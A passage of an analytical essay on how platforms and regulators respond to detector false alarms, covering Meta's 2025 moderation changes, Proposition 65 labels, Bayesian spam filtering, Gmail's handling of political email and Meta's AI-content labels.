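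A Meta spokesman replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase during 2025 (The Star's *Watchdog*, 2026). Both statements could be true, because comments to 100 prominent politicians are a tiny part of what people see on Facebook. The CCDH's count is also subject to the base-rate problem. If its detector wrongly marked one harmless comment in a thousand as a threat, it would produce about 8,000 false alarms, nearly as many as the 9,400 threats it found. But a constant error rate wouldn't make the number quadruple unless the number of comments also grew enormously.

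It is harder to show that Meta's change caused the increase. Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports that the CCDH's researchers also pointed to greater exposure to political content. The CCDH also found a fivefold rise in violent threats and wishes of harm against ten candidates on X before the 2026 midterm elections, according to Christopher's *Midterms highlight rise in hate speech*. The comparison is imperfect because the rise on X came later and X had also loosened its moderation.

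The ADL, a group that campaigns against antisemitism, collected 337,763 comments from the Facebook pages of 30 Jewish members of Congress in early 2025 and blamed Meta's new policy for a spike in hatred. Meta answered that its rules before January would also have allowed all but one of the examples in the report, according to JNS's *Spike in Jew-hatred towards Jewish lawmakers due to new Meta policy*. If so, the examples are little evidence of the policy's effect.

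### Other reasons to soften

False alarms may not have been Meta's main reason for softening its enforcement in January 2025. Artists, LGBTQ+ groups, advocates for Palestinians and others had long complained about wrongful removals, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation had criticized Meta's moderation for more than a decade. These complaints help explain why Meta might want to soften its enforcement, but not why it did so then.

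Politics explains the timing better. Many observers saw the decision to end fact-checking in the United States, part of the same announcement, as an attempt to appease the incoming Trump administration. That administration was also about to take office when Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, conceded shortly before the announcement that "our error rates are too high", according to The National News Desk's *Meta says it's moderating too harshly*. But a former member of Meta's content policy team argued in Tech Policy Press' *Embracing Expression at Meta Requires Changes That Transcend Politics* that politics was only part of the reason, since Zuckerberg had defended free expression in similar terms in 2019.

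Meta also relaxed its restrictions on speech about topics such as gender, and that part of the package can't have been a fix for false alarms. When Meta removed a post that the old rules forbade, the detector had worked correctly, so allowing such posts is a change of policy.

Other parts are harder to classify, but each explanation would produce a different pattern of changes. If false alarms are the reason, we would expect a deployer to soften the systems with the lowest precision first and restore stronger action once their precision improves. A political motive should produce changes around elections and on contested topics, and leave equally inaccurate systems elsewhere unchanged. A company that has come to value free speech more would probably soften even where its detectors rarely err.

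If a deployer softens enforcement because of competition, it should be following its rivals or responding to users who leave for them. Meta replaced its American fact-checkers with Community Notes, a system of user-written notes that X had made popular, but copying a rival's method is weak evidence that Meta feared losing users to X. If a deployer softens enforcement to save money, its spending on review should fall too. Meta promised more staff for appeals in January 2025, which suggests that cost was not the main reason then. Cost may matter more now. APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* describes job cuts in May 2026 that reached safety teams, and mentions reports of a plan to replace 90% of content moderation with AI.

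The best evidence would be a list of the systems Meta switched off and the precision of each system before the change, but Meta's published precision figures are averages for whole platforms. Based on public information, false alarms plausibly explain the higher thresholds and the audits, while politics or views about speech better explain the timing and the new rules.

### Warnings that protect the business

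A warning can also be vague because giving no warning is legally risky. Proposition 65, a 1986 California law, requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to chemicals that the state lists as causing cancer or reproductive harm. Since 2018, a business has been able to comply with a short label, such as "WARNING: Cancer" and a web address, that doesn't name a chemical. The state's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment intended the short label for small products, but businesses put it on refrigerators and washing machines too.

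OEHHA complained in its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2023) that many businesses used the short label "prophylactically", to avoid lawsuits, and that this diluted the warnings people needed. Between 2019 and early 2023, it sent 40 letters asking businesses about the exposures behind their warnings. Most of the businesses did not identify an exposure that was likely to need a warning. One pet-bed company told a customer who phoned that nothing in the product could cause cancer, and that it believed it had to put the warning on everything.

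The same inequality explains the company's behavior if *B* is the cost of the lawsuit a warning prevents and *H* is the cost of a needless warning to the business. If a lawsuit would cost 1,000 times as much as a needless label, the company saves money on average by adding the label whenever the chance of needing it exceeds about 0.1%. The threat of a lawsuit is real, since private parties issued more than 5,000 notices of violation in 2025, according to National Law Review's *2025 California Proposition 65 Trends* (2026), and Greenberg Traurig's *Proposition 65 in 2026* (2026) counted over 2,600 more partway through the following year. Most of the harm from the extra warnings falls on shoppers. One shop worker told OEHHA that some customers had become numb to the labels, while others were frustrated that nobody could tell them which chemical was involved.

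Here the vagueness came from fear of failing to warn, and it produced false alarms rather than hiding them. To fix this, California now requires the short label to name at least one chemical, which lengthens it from 2–5 words to 8–14, according to OEHHA's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2024). The agency expects some businesses to discover, once they have to name a chemical, that they have nothing to warn about.

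That remains a prediction, because the old label is still legal. OEHHA first proposed putting the name of a chemical back on the label in January 2021, let the proposal lapse and started again. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs notes that the new rule took effect on January 1, 2025, but gives businesses until January 1, 2028 to comply, seven years after the first proposal.

### When a miss makes the news

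A publicized miss pushes deployers in the opposite direction. It raises *B*, because a correct block now also averts a scandal. With *H* at 20 and a precision of 8.7%, blocking passes the test once *B* exceeds about 210. An action that was too harsh before the miss can therefore look justified after it, even though the detector is no more accurate.

The former Meta employee recalls that people inside and outside the company used the pandemic, the unrest after the killing of George Floyd and the 2020 election to push for more restrictions. Anthropic likewise tightened the safeguards on Fable 5 after a reported bypass. Complaints about false alarms tend to come steadily, while scandals about misses are rare and sudden, so a deployer that responds to both may loosen its system gradually and tighten it abruptly.

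## Spam filters: moving mail to a folder instead of deleting it

Spam filtering is an early and well-documented case of false alarms leading people to choose a milder action. In the late 1990s, researchers began training software to recognize spam, or unwanted bulk email. The software made few mistakes, but deleting everything it caught would still have destroyed mail people needed. The researchers worked out how high the probability of spam must be before a filter deletes a message, and how much lower it can be if someone can recover the message.

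### How a Bayesian filter scores a message

A Bayesian filter learns from a collection of spam and a collection of good mail. It compares how often each word occurs in the two collections, then combines the evidence from all the words in a new message into a probability that the message is spam.

Graham (2002), a programmer, explains a simple version in *A Plan for Spam*. Suppose a word occurs 90 times in 4,000 spam messages and 10 times in 4,000 good ones. On that evidence alone, a message containing the word has a 90% chance of being spam, because 90 / (90 + 10) = 0.9. If the words in a message have the individual probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, the combined probability is

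*P* = *p*₁*p*₂…*p*ₙ / (*p*₁*p*₂…*p*ₙ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ))

In Graham's mail, "madam" and "promotion" each had a spam probability of 0.99, and "sorry" had a probability of 0.08. A message judged on those three words alone would score about 0.999, because one innocent word barely offsets two suspicious ones. The actual message also contained "shortest" and "mandatory", which were rare in Graham's spam. Graham's program used the 15 strongest indicators and gave the message a score of 0.90.

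The formula treats each word as a separate piece of evidence, which is why researchers call the method "naive" Bayes. But "madam" and "promotion" probably appear in the same messages, so counting them separately overstates the evidence. This pushes scores toward 0 or 1, and Graham found few in between. The scores are therefore useful for sorting mail but unreliable as probabilities.

### How much worse it is to lose a good message

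In 1998, Sahami, Dumais and colleagues tested a spam filter in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*. They considered losing good mail far worse than seeing junk, so their filter classified a message as junk only if its score exceeded 99.9%. In a week of one person's real mail, it caught 36 of 45 junk messages and misfiled 3 of 177 good ones. One of the three was spam that somebody had forwarded as a curiosity, and the other two were news stories of little interest to the recipient. The researchers concluded that such a filter was ready for practical use.

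Two later papers made the trade-off explicit: Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues (2000), in *An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering*, and a companion paper, *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*. They count losing a good message as λ (lambda) times as bad as letting a spam message through. Under the previous section's rule for how accurate a flag has to be, with *H* = λ and *B* = 1, a filter should block a message if its probability *P* of being spam satisfies

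*P* > λ / (1 + λ)

The researchers chose three values of λ to represent different ways of handling blocked mail. The table shows the best result for each value on one researcher's own mail, 618 good messages and 481 spam. The last column divides the λ-weighted error count without a filter by the count with one, so a figure below 1 means the user would be better off without the filter.

| λ | Threshold | What happens to a blocked message | Spam caught | Cost without filter ÷ cost with filter |
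|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | It goes back to the sender, whose extra work does not count | 84% | 4.95 |
| 9 | 0.9 | It goes back to the sender, whose extra work counts | 76% | 2.83 |
| 999 | 0.999 | The software deletes it | 47% | 0.15 |

At the strictest threshold, almost 99% of the messages the filter blocked were spam, but it also blocked about 3 of the 618 good messages. At λ = 999, losing those three counts as much as missing about 3,000 spam messages, far more than the 481 in the whole collection. By this measure, deleting the blocked mail was nearly seven times as bad as having no filter.

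In the companion paper, which tested the filter on spam mixed with messages from a linguistics mailing list, the filter beat having no filter at λ = 999 only when it used exactly 300 words as evidence and happened to lose no good mail. Androutsopoulos and colleagues doubted that anyone could find the right number of words in advance. They concluded that the filter was not viable if it deleted the mail it blocked, but was useful if it had a safety net.

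One safeguard was to return a blocked message to its sender with a request to send it again to a private, unfiltered address. The request could include a riddle, such as naming the capital of France, because it would be impractical for spammers to answer thousands of riddles by hand.

In a follow-up, *Stacking classifiers for anti-spam filtering of e-mail*, Sakkis, Androutsopoulos and colleagues kept λ = 1 but used it to represent a milder action than before, in which the filter delivered the message marked as possibly spam. They did not test deletion because the earlier results for it had been unstable. They still improved the detector by combining two classifiers that tended to make different mistakes. At λ = 1, the combination caught 89.6% of the spam, compared with 82.4% and 88.6% for the two separately, and almost 99% of what it flagged was spam.

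### What a junk folder changes

A junk folder hides blocked mail but lets the recipient retrieve it without the sender's help. None of the three λ values fits this arrangement, because the harm from misfiling a legitimate message depends on whether the recipient finds it in time.

Suppose deleting a spam message is 1 unit of trouble, rescuing a misfiled good message is also 1, and permanently losing a good message is 999. If the recipient finds a share *r* of the misfiled messages, misfiling one causes an average of λ = *r* + 999(1 − *r*) units of trouble.

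| Misfiled messages that the recipient finds | λ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 0.5 |
| 99% | 11 | 0.917 |
| 90% | 101 | 0.990 |
| 50% | 500 | 0.998 |
| None | 999 | 0.999 |

Moving suspected spam to a folder instead of deleting it allows a much more aggressive filter if the user finds nearly every legitimate message moved by mistake. If the user finds only half of them, the threshold for moving a message should be almost as strict as the threshold for deleting one.

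Graham noticed in 2002 that the more accurate a filter becomes, the less reason people have to check the folder, so each remaining false alarm does more damage. If one message in a thousand in the folder is good and checking each takes a second, finding it takes about 17 minutes. One blogger gave up filtering because, with about 20 spam messages for every real one, deleting the spam by hand was easier than searching the folder for rare mistakes (diary @ telent, *Paul Graham, A Plan for Spam*, 2002).

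Graham responded by biasing the detector itself against false alarms. The program counted every occurrence of a word in good mail twice, so a word that occurred 90 times in spam and 10 times in good mail would score 90 / (90 + 20), or 0.82, instead of 0.9. It gave words it had never seen a score of 0.4, which leans slightly toward good mail. Graham treated a message as spam above 0.9, the threshold for λ = 9, but noted that the exact figure hardly mattered because few scores fell in the middle. In tests on only Graham's own mail, the filter missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages and produced no false alarms. In a sequel, *Better Bayesian Filtering*, Graham argued that every spam filter should have a setting for accepting more spam in exchange for fewer false alarms.

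In July 2015, Google said that spam made up less than 0.1% of the average Gmail inbox and that less than 0.05% of wanted mail went to the spam folder. At that rate, someone who receives 20 wanted emails a day would lose at most about one every 100 days, which gives them little reason to keep checking the folder. The figures are old, and the average could hide a much higher error rate for one kind of mail. The figure for misfiled mail may also be too low, because a service learns about these errors mainly when people move messages back to the inbox.

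There is little direct evidence of how often people look in the spam folder. *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (Iqbal, Khan and colleagues, 2022) says that users open it "very infrequently", but gives no data. The paper is mainly about campaign email, where a message in the wrong folder can cost a politician money.

### Unequal filtering in the 2020 campaign

Iqbal and colleagues, at North Carolina State University, created 102 email accounts on Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo and signed them up for messages from 236 candidates in the 2020 US elections. Between July and November they collected more than 318,000 emails. In accounts that nobody touched, Gmail sent 67.6% of Republican emails and 8.2% of Democratic ones to the spam folder. Outlook flagged more Democratic emails than Republican ones (95.8% against 75.4%), as did Yahoo, by 14.2 percentage points.

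The study clearly shows unequal filtering, but whether it shows false alarms depends on the definition of spam. If spam means unsolicited mail, everything the services flagged was a false alarm, because the researchers had signed up for it. By that standard, Outlook's treatment of Democrats was the worst result in the study. But Google defines spam as mail the user does not want, and these accounts had no real users. Gmail's gap between the parties could mean that it blocked Republican emails subscribers would have wanted, or that it delivered Democratic emails they would not have wanted.

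The gap doesn't show that Gmail penalized Republicans for their politics, either. When the researchers paired Republican and Democratic emails that were similar in format or topic, the difference in Gmail remained above 40 percentage points, so capital letters or the number of links probably don't explain it. But they could not pair senders by reputation, such as how often other people had reported their mail. The two parties also used partly different mailing companies, though the researchers thought this was an unlikely cause because all the companies were large. They said the filters might have learned from voters who marked campaign emails as spam, and they saw no reason to suspect deliberate bias.

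The researchers also tested what happened when an account's user corrected the filter. In Gmail it made a large difference:

| What the researchers did in Gmail | Democratic emails flagged | Republican emails flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.2% | 67.6% |
| Repeatedly moved everything in the inbox to spam | 54.2% | 83.9% |
| Repeatedly moved everything in spam to the inbox | 0% | 5.3% |

Gmail users who wanted Republican emails could get nearly all of them delivered to the inbox by moving earlier ones out of the spam folder. Just reading the emails had almost no effect. In Outlook, moving every email out of the spam folder lowered the share marked as spam by only 5 percentage points for Democratic emails and 8.3 for Republican ones, so users could recover individual messages but did little to prevent later errors.

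### From complaints to exemptions

In 2022 the Republican National Committee and two other party committees complained to the Federal Election Commission, the agency that enforces campaign finance law. They argued that Google had in effect helped Democrats by filtering out more Republican fundraising emails than Democratic ones.

Google proposed to exempt registered campaigns from Gmail's spam detection and asked the Federal Election Commission to confirm that this would not break election rules. The commission agreed in August, according to *Gmail is now officially allowed to spam-proof politicians’ emails*. TechRadar's *Your Gmail inbox could soon be chock-full of political campaign emails* reports that candidates, parties and the political action committees of leading politicians could apply. Android Central's *Gmail starts pilot program to exempt political emails from spam filter* explains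 that Gmail would show a notice with a campaign's first email, and later ones would keep arriving unless the user opted out. Recipients therefore had to reject mail that the filter might previously have kept from them.

The pilot ran from September 13, 2022 to January 31, 2023, according to Google's *Gmail Verified Sender Program Pilot technical implementation*. In October 2022, the RNC sued Google for "throttling" its emails. Google replied that the committee had not signed up for the pilot. A federal court later dismissed the case, and the judge called the RNC's claims "pure speculation", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Google just made it easier for campaigns to send you fundraising emails* (2026). The FEC also dismissed the Republicans' complaint. The judge in the RNC's case had found no facts that suggested hostility or bad faith, but that finding does not show how much wanted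 mail Gmail misfiled.

The dispute revived in the summer of 2025. On August 28, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) wrote to the chief executive of Google's parent company about *Potential FTC Act Violations Related to Partisan Administration of Gmail*. The letter relied on recent reporting, including a New York Post article, which said Gmail had flagged Republican fundraising emails as "dangerous" but not similar Democratic ones (MediaPost's *FTC Warns Google Over Allegedly Partisan Spam Filters* quotes the passage). Google answered that its filters apply equally to all senders regardless of ideology, according to TechRadar's *The FTC thinks Gmail is discriminating with “partisan” spam filters*.

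On June 30, a Republican consulting firm told Google that Gmail was flagging emails linked to WinRed, the party's online donation platform. On September 15, Google stopped using a popular blacklist that was wrongly flagging emails, as Barrabi (2026) reports in *Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year*. Between those dates, first-time donations through WinRed were 75% below normal across Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, according to a study by Cameron Ellis and Lars Powell. Donations had also fallen by 83% among Outlook users between February and April of that year.

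These figures are better evidence of false alarms than the 2020 study, because people who would have donated presumably wanted the emails. Few of these people seem to have rescued the messages from their spam folders, although people are less likely to look there for a fundraising appeal than for a missing invoice. The total loss is less certain, because it depends heavily on the value assigned to each donor. Ellis and Powell estimated that the two episodes cost Republicans 142,126 first-time donations worth $117 million, or about $820 each. The losses occurred at three competing services, which points to a shared technical fault more than to partisanship at Google.

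Google fixed the fault 11 weeks after the first warning by removing a bad source of evidence, which made the detector more accurate. The 2022 exemption had switched the detector off for one group of senders without changing it.

In August 2026, Google announced a program for political senders, starting September 8. According to *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters* (Greenwood, 2026), campaigns must register with an election authority, pass identity and background checks, and keep the share of their emails that users mark as spam below 0.3% over any 14-day period. A campaign that emails a million people could therefore draw almost 3,000 complaints each time and still qualify. Kenneth Pennington, a Democratic strategist, called the program a "VIP lane" and feared that Google had given in to Republican pressure.

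The new program may not bypass the filters, despite the headline. NGP VAN's *Gmail Verified Sender Program*, a guide from a company that sells campaign software, says Google will still consider a sender's reputation, complaints and how recipients respond when deciding where a message goes. CaptainDNS's *Gmail verifies the sender, not the desire to receive those emails* gives the same account of Google's documentation, and adds that senders who reach the complaint limit risk a seven-day suspension or permanent removal. If both are right, the program gives the filter more information about the sender and is easier to defend than the pilot. Amanda Elliott, a Republican strategist, told the newspaper that the program may show whether Republican emails go to spam because of their politics or because campaigns run their mailings badly.

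### Did the junk folder lose information?

Moving suspected spam to a junk folder was better for nearly everyone than deleting it would have been at the same error rates. The folder keeps the message and plainly labels it as spam, and in Gmail at least, people who recover legitimate mail from it improve the filter. Researchers kept working on detection after ruling out deletion, so the folder did not replace better detection or weaken the intervention.

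But returning mail to the sender, the safeguard that Androutsopoulos and colleagues proposed, lets the sender know that the message did not arrive, so they can phone instead. If the filter moves the message to a junk folder, the sender hears nothing, and the recipient finds out only by looking there. Most people who lose mail this way never complain because they never know. Political campaigns noticed because they send enough email to measure how much of it reaches inboxes.

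According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts must authenticate them, avoid sending unwanted mail and make it easy to unsubscribe. Since November 2025, Gmail has increasingly rejected messages that break its requirements. Rejection is harsher than moving mail to the junk folder, but the sending system receives an error it can act on, and a legitimate sender can check for a missing authentication record and fix it.

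## How "Made with AI" became "AI info"

Meta made its labels for AI-generated pictures vaguer and harder to find, whereas spam filters moved to a milder action but kept a blunt label. Meta's changes took less than five months and came after photographers complained that Instagram and Facebook had marked their real photographs "Made with AI".

### What the label detected

The label began as a milder alternative to deletion. In May 2023, a Facebook user posted a video of President Biden and his granddaughter exchanging "I Voted" stickers, edited to repeat one moment so that it looked indecent. Meta left the video up, and a complaint reached the Oversight Board, which Meta set up and funds to review its content decisions. In February 2024, the Board advised Meta to label misleading altered media instead of removing it, according to Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025). In May 2024, Meta began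 labeling a wider range of pictures, video and audio.

Meta relied partly on users to declare AI-generated pictures and partly on metadata, the information that software stores in a file alongside the picture. Meta's Nick Clegg described tools that would look for the "AI generated" information in two technical standards, according to IPTC, which maintains one of them. The other comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose standard records where a file came from and how people edited it.

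Image generators that follow these standards mark their output, and so does ordinary editing software when someone uses an AI feature in it. Suppose a photographer paints over a speck of dust with Photoshop's Generative Fill, which uses an image generator. Photoshop records in the file's metadata that generative AI was involved, and Instagram detects this and adds the label. Each of these steps works as intended, but a viewer who reads "Made with AI" may conclude that the scene never existed, when the metadata recorded only that someone had used an AI tool on the file.

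IPTC's vocabulary has one code for media created by a trained model and another for a composite, in which AI-generated material forms part of a picture that came from elsewhere. If software used the codes properly, Instagram could tell whether AI had made a picture or only edited it, but its first label covered both. Neither code shows whether an edit mattered, since removing dust from a photograph of a street and adding a burning car to it can both produce a composite.

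People can also easily strip metadata from a file before they post it, and not every generator attaches it. So honest photographers using mainstream software were likely to get the label, while anyone who wanted to pass off a synthetic picture as real could easily avoid it.

### Two changes in 2024

In the weeks after the launch, photographers posted examples of real pictures that carried the label. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, found it on a photograph of a basketball game and could not remove it. PetaPixel's tests had shown that the label did not even mark retouching consistently.

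Meta later wrote up the episode for the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies and civil society groups. According to the Partnership on AI's summary, *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, Meta found that minor AI edits were triggering the "Made with AI" label, which surprised many creators. "Direct disclosure" means telling the audience rather than storing the information in the file. Meta then changed the wording to "AI info" to cover content either made or edited with AI.

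Meta changed the label from "Made with AI" to "AI info" on July 1, 2024. It said that its labels had not always matched people's expectations or given enough context, and that users could click the new one to learn more. In September, Meta moved the label to the post's menu for content that AI tools had only edited, so people see it only if they open the menu. Meta kept a visible label on content it detected as AI-generated.

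Four pictures show what a viewer would have seen at each stage:

| Picture | From May 2024 | From July 2024 | From September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly AI-generated, metadata intact | "Made with AI" | "AI info" | "AI info" |
| Real photograph, dust removed with an AI tool that leaves metadata | "Made with AI" | "AI info" | "AI info" in the menu |
| Real photograph, burning car added with the same tool | "Made with AI" | "AI info" | "AI info" in the menu |
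| Wholly AI-generated, metadata stripped | No label | No label | No label |

The July change removed the false statement in the second row by making the label less informative there and in the first and third rows. "AI info" fits a retouched portrait and an invented explosion equally well. The September change used better evidence, because it separated editing from generation, and it gave photographers most of what they wanted. But it also hid the label on the photograph with the burning car, which may mislead people more than a wholly synthetic picture would, because everything else in it is real.

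After September, Meta had less need for the vague wording. It had moved the label on retouched photographs into the menu, and "Made with AI" correctly described most of the pictures that still had a visible label. Some doubtful cases remained, such as users labeling something they had only edited. Meta could have used "Made with AI" where the metadata supported it and "AI info" elsewhere, but it kept "AI info" for everything.

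Another possible label, "Edited with AI", would have been true of both composites. But a photographer who removed a speck could still fairly object that a colleague who removed the same speck with an older tool got no label. *Can AI be developed and used responsibly?*, a Content Authenticity Initiative interview about the Partnership on AI's case studies, explains that distinguishing making from editing is not enough because many people do not care about color correction or cosmetic changes. They want to know whether an edit changes the meaning of a picture or deceives them, which the interview says is very hard to define.

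Partnership on AI (2024) accordingly recommended defining more clearly which uses of AI are "material" and describing content more fully, whether or not AI had played a part. Better detection would mean judging how significant an edit is, which is far harder than reading a code in a file. Meta's changes were a reasonable emergency fix for photographers whose work had been wrongly labeled, but the longer the vague wording remains after the emergency, the more the changes seem to weaken the label.

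### A trillion label views

Meta has published one set of figures on how people use the label, covering October 1 to 29, 2024, shortly after the second change. It counts a view each time an app draws the label on the screen, and an action each time someone interacts with it, such as by clicking to learn more. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| App | Label views | Label actions | Actions per view |
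|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Over 1 trillion | Over 60 million | About 0.006%, or 1 in 17,000 |
| Facebook | Over 380 billion | Over 26 million | About 0.007%, or 1 in 15,000 |
| Threads | Over 150 million | Over 480,000 | About 0.3%, or 1 in 300 |

Meta published these numbers to show the impact of the Board's recommendation and called the engagement "notable". The totals are large, but on Instagram and Facebook fewer than one view in 10,000 led to any action.

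The low click rate matters because the "AI info" label doesn't tell people what they need to know unless they click. "Made with AI" told people in the label itself that AI had made something, while "AI info" puts the explanation behind a click. More than 99.99% of the times the label appeared on Instagram, nobody clicked it, so whatever Meta wrote there about why a post had the label went unread.

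But counting views may understate people's curiosity. The same person can scroll past hundreds of labels in a month and has little reason to open a second one after reading the explanation once. If Instagram had 2 billion users at the time, which is a plausible assumption, they would have had about 17 labels a day on their screens on average, and the 60 million actions could have come from as many as 3% of them. That many labels a day also makes habituation a concern.

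A third measure is the share of labeled posts whose label at least one person acted on. On Instagram, this was over 13 million of the 330 million labeled posts that anyone viewed, or about 4%. It was under 2% on Facebook and just under 10% on Threads. These percentages depend on how many people see each post, since a post with a million views has many more chances to get a click than a post with ten.

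Threads users clicked the label about 50 times as often per view as Instagram users did. Meta doesn't explain why. Threads users may be more curious about AI, or the app may put the label where it's easier to tap, but a gap this large is a reason not to treat the click rate as a measure of how much people care.

Meta published no rate for "Made with AI", so the figures also cannot show whether the wording change reduced people's interest. They do not measure how many labels were correct, how many AI-generated posts had no label, or what viewers believed after seeing a label, which researchers have studied by asking readers in experiments. Meta warned that its count might leave out some content edited with AI, so the figures provide little information about the labels it had just moved into the menu.

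### The fake video from Haifa

Meta made its label vaguer in response to false alarms, but the Oversight Board has been more concerned about misses. In November 2025 it ruled on footage of a protest in Serbia to which somebody had added chants of "Duterte", so that it appeared to show supporters of the former Philippine president demonstrating in the Netherlands. In *Manipulated Video Should Have High-Risk Label*, the Board agreed with Meta that the video could stay up but said it needed a stronger label. It also asked Meta to explain its labels publicly, since the most detailed description of them was in the Board's own decisions.

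Those decisions describe three labels. Meta applies "AI Info" automatically when it finds the metadata, or when a user declares that AI was involved. A "High Risk" label is for digitally altered content with a "particularly high risk of materially deceiving the public" on an important matter, and a "High Risk AI" label is for such content that also shows reliable signs of AI. Only Meta's in-house policy staff can apply the two high-risk labels, after someone escalates the content to them. None of the three labels reduces a post's reach, although users who try to share the post may get a pop-up message.

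A second case showed that this arrangement could miss even a widely viewed AI-generated video. On June 15, 2025, two days into a war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page that presented itself as a news source posted the video, which showed ruined buildings, with the words "Live now" and the name of Haifa, an Israeli city. The page had 161,000 followers, and its user was in the Philippines. The post drew more than 700,000 views and never carried a label, according to the Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026).

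Each route to a label failed for a different reason:

- Meta could automatically label only still images, so metadata could not have triggered a label on a video.
- The user did not declare that AI had made the video, and a page posing as a news outlet had no reason to.
- Six users reported the post nine times in all, but Meta's automated systems did not give it priority for human review.
- A classifier for misinformation flagged it on the day it appeared and put it in the queue for outside fact-checkers, who never got to it.
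- Meta's policy staff looked at the video only after the Board had taken up the case, and decided that too much time had passed for a label to be relevant.

So Meta's software did detect something wrong with the post, but the flag had no effect because Meta's systems send fact-checkers more posts than they can review. It is unclear how many of the other posts in the queue were harmless, but with a backlog that large, the worst posts can go unreviewed whether the rest are false alarms or lesser falsehoods.

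In *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* (2025), Meta defended leaving the video up by saying that it removes misinformation likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm and tries to reduce the spread of other kinds. The Board agreed that the video did not meet the standard for removal, but said that Meta should have applied the "High Risk AI" label, which would have restricted speech much less than deletion. It also rejected Meta's argument about timing, because the Board's researchers found several unlabeled copies of the video circulating weeks later.

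The video was eventually removed for another reason. The Board's questions led Meta to investigate the page and disable three administrators' accounts for misrepresenting their identity, artificially boosting engagement and having links to a disabled account. This also removed the page and its posts. Evidence about the accounts' behavior justified a stronger action than Meta had been willing to take on the content.

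### What the Board asked for

The Board announced its decision on March 10, 2026, with seven recommendations. The most relevant here was that Meta apply its high-risk labels "much more frequently", with automated systems and ordinary reviewers passing far more content to the staff who can apply them. The Board also wanted stronger detection tools for images, audio and video, and data on how well they perform in each language and country. It told Meta to show users a file's history wherever that information exists, and to attach such information to everything its own AI tools produce. Researchers had found that only some of the images and video from Meta's tools received proper labels.

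Some Board members thought even this was too mild. They argued that a label does little in wartime unless Meta also stops recommending the content or shows it to fewer people.

The Board would consider its recommendation on high-risk labels fulfilled once new routes exist and Meta reports how many labels it applied in each quarter of 2026. That number would show whether Meta uses the labels at all, but it could rise either because Meta finds more deceptive videos or because it mislabels more genuine ones. In a war, a "High Risk AI" label on real footage of an attack would be a serious false alarm, since people already dismiss authentic footage as fake. The performance data the Board requested for detection tools would be a better guide than the number of labels.

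Meta replied on May 8, 2026. Mansour (2026), in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*, gives the answers from the point of view of the Board, which Mansour co-chairs:

| Recommendation | Meta's reply |
|---|---|
| A separate set of rules for AI-generated content | Declined |
| Less dependence on outside partners to spot dangerous misinformation | Already part of its work |
| Visible file histories; better detection; marking the output of Meta's own tools | Partly implemented |
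| Far more high-risk labels | Assessing feasibility |
| A clear explanation of penalties for failing to declare AI content | Assessing feasibility |

"Assessing feasibility" commits Meta to nothing, and Mansour notes that a few earlier recommendations have had that status for more than two years. But Meta has fully or partly implemented 75% of the Board's recommendations since 2021, so the reply is not necessarily a polite refusal.

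EFCSN (2026), a network of European fact-checking organizations, argued that the threshold of "particularly high risk" is too high. In a comment on another case, about an apparently AI-generated video of the Hungarian politician Péter Magyar, it said Meta should add a label whenever content has a reasonable risk of misleading a significant part of the public. The Board never ruled on that argument because the user deleted the post and the case lapsed.

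Meta's disclosure rules leave another gap because they require users to label realistic video and audio they created digitally, but not images. A realistic AI-generated photograph without metadata can therefore appear unlabeled even if no one has broken the rules.

### From "AI creator" to "AI-generated profile"

Instagram has also moved in the opposite direction, toward plainer wording. In the spring of 2026 it introduced an optional "AI creator" label for accounts that regularly use AI tools, as Social Media Today reported. But the phrase could describe either a human artist who works with an image generator or a character who does not exist.

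On August 31, 2026, Instagram renamed the label to "AI-generated profile". In an announcement quoted in MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label*, Instagram said the new wording should make it clearer when a profile features an AI-generated person. It had heard that "people don't like seeing a profile that seems human" and later learning that it isn't. Instagram also began limiting the reach of unlabeled profiles that feature AI-generated people, which makes it harder for those profiles to earn money.

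This time Instagram cited complaints from viewers who felt deceived, whereas the 2024 complaints had come from creators who felt falsely accused. The difference could explain why one label became vaguer and the other plainer, although MediaPost also mentions regulatory pressure. The new label's claim is also narrower and easier to get right, because whether a person exists usually has a definite answer, while the amount of AI in a photograph is a matter of degree.

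Enforcement will still produce errors, because Instagram has to decide which unlabeled profiles feature AI-generated people. A real person mistaken for an AI-generated one, perhaps because they use heavy filters, would lose part of their audience, which is more harmful than an unwanted tag on a photograph.

YouTube has made a similar choice for video. *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* says that YouTube is moving its label for photorealistic content that AI has generated or meaningfully altered to a more prominent place, which on long videos is directly below the player. The word "meaningfully" excludes trivial edits, such as removing a speck of dust, and a service that limits a label to important cases can display it prominently.

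European law draws a comparable line. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) reports that new labeling rules took effect on August 2, 2026. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of generative AI to mark its output so that software can detect it, but exempts tools that assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input. Reinisch (2026), who runs Meta's public policy in Europe, announced in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* that Meta would sign the accompanying code, and warned against "a growing array of different labels" that would overwhelm people. Fewer labels with more definite wording would also meet that objection, which someone who sees 17 labels a day may well share.

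### Detectors for AI-written text

Detectors for AI-written text have less evidence to work with because copied and pasted text carries no metadata, which leaves only the words themselves. Two companies handled the resulting uncertainty differently.

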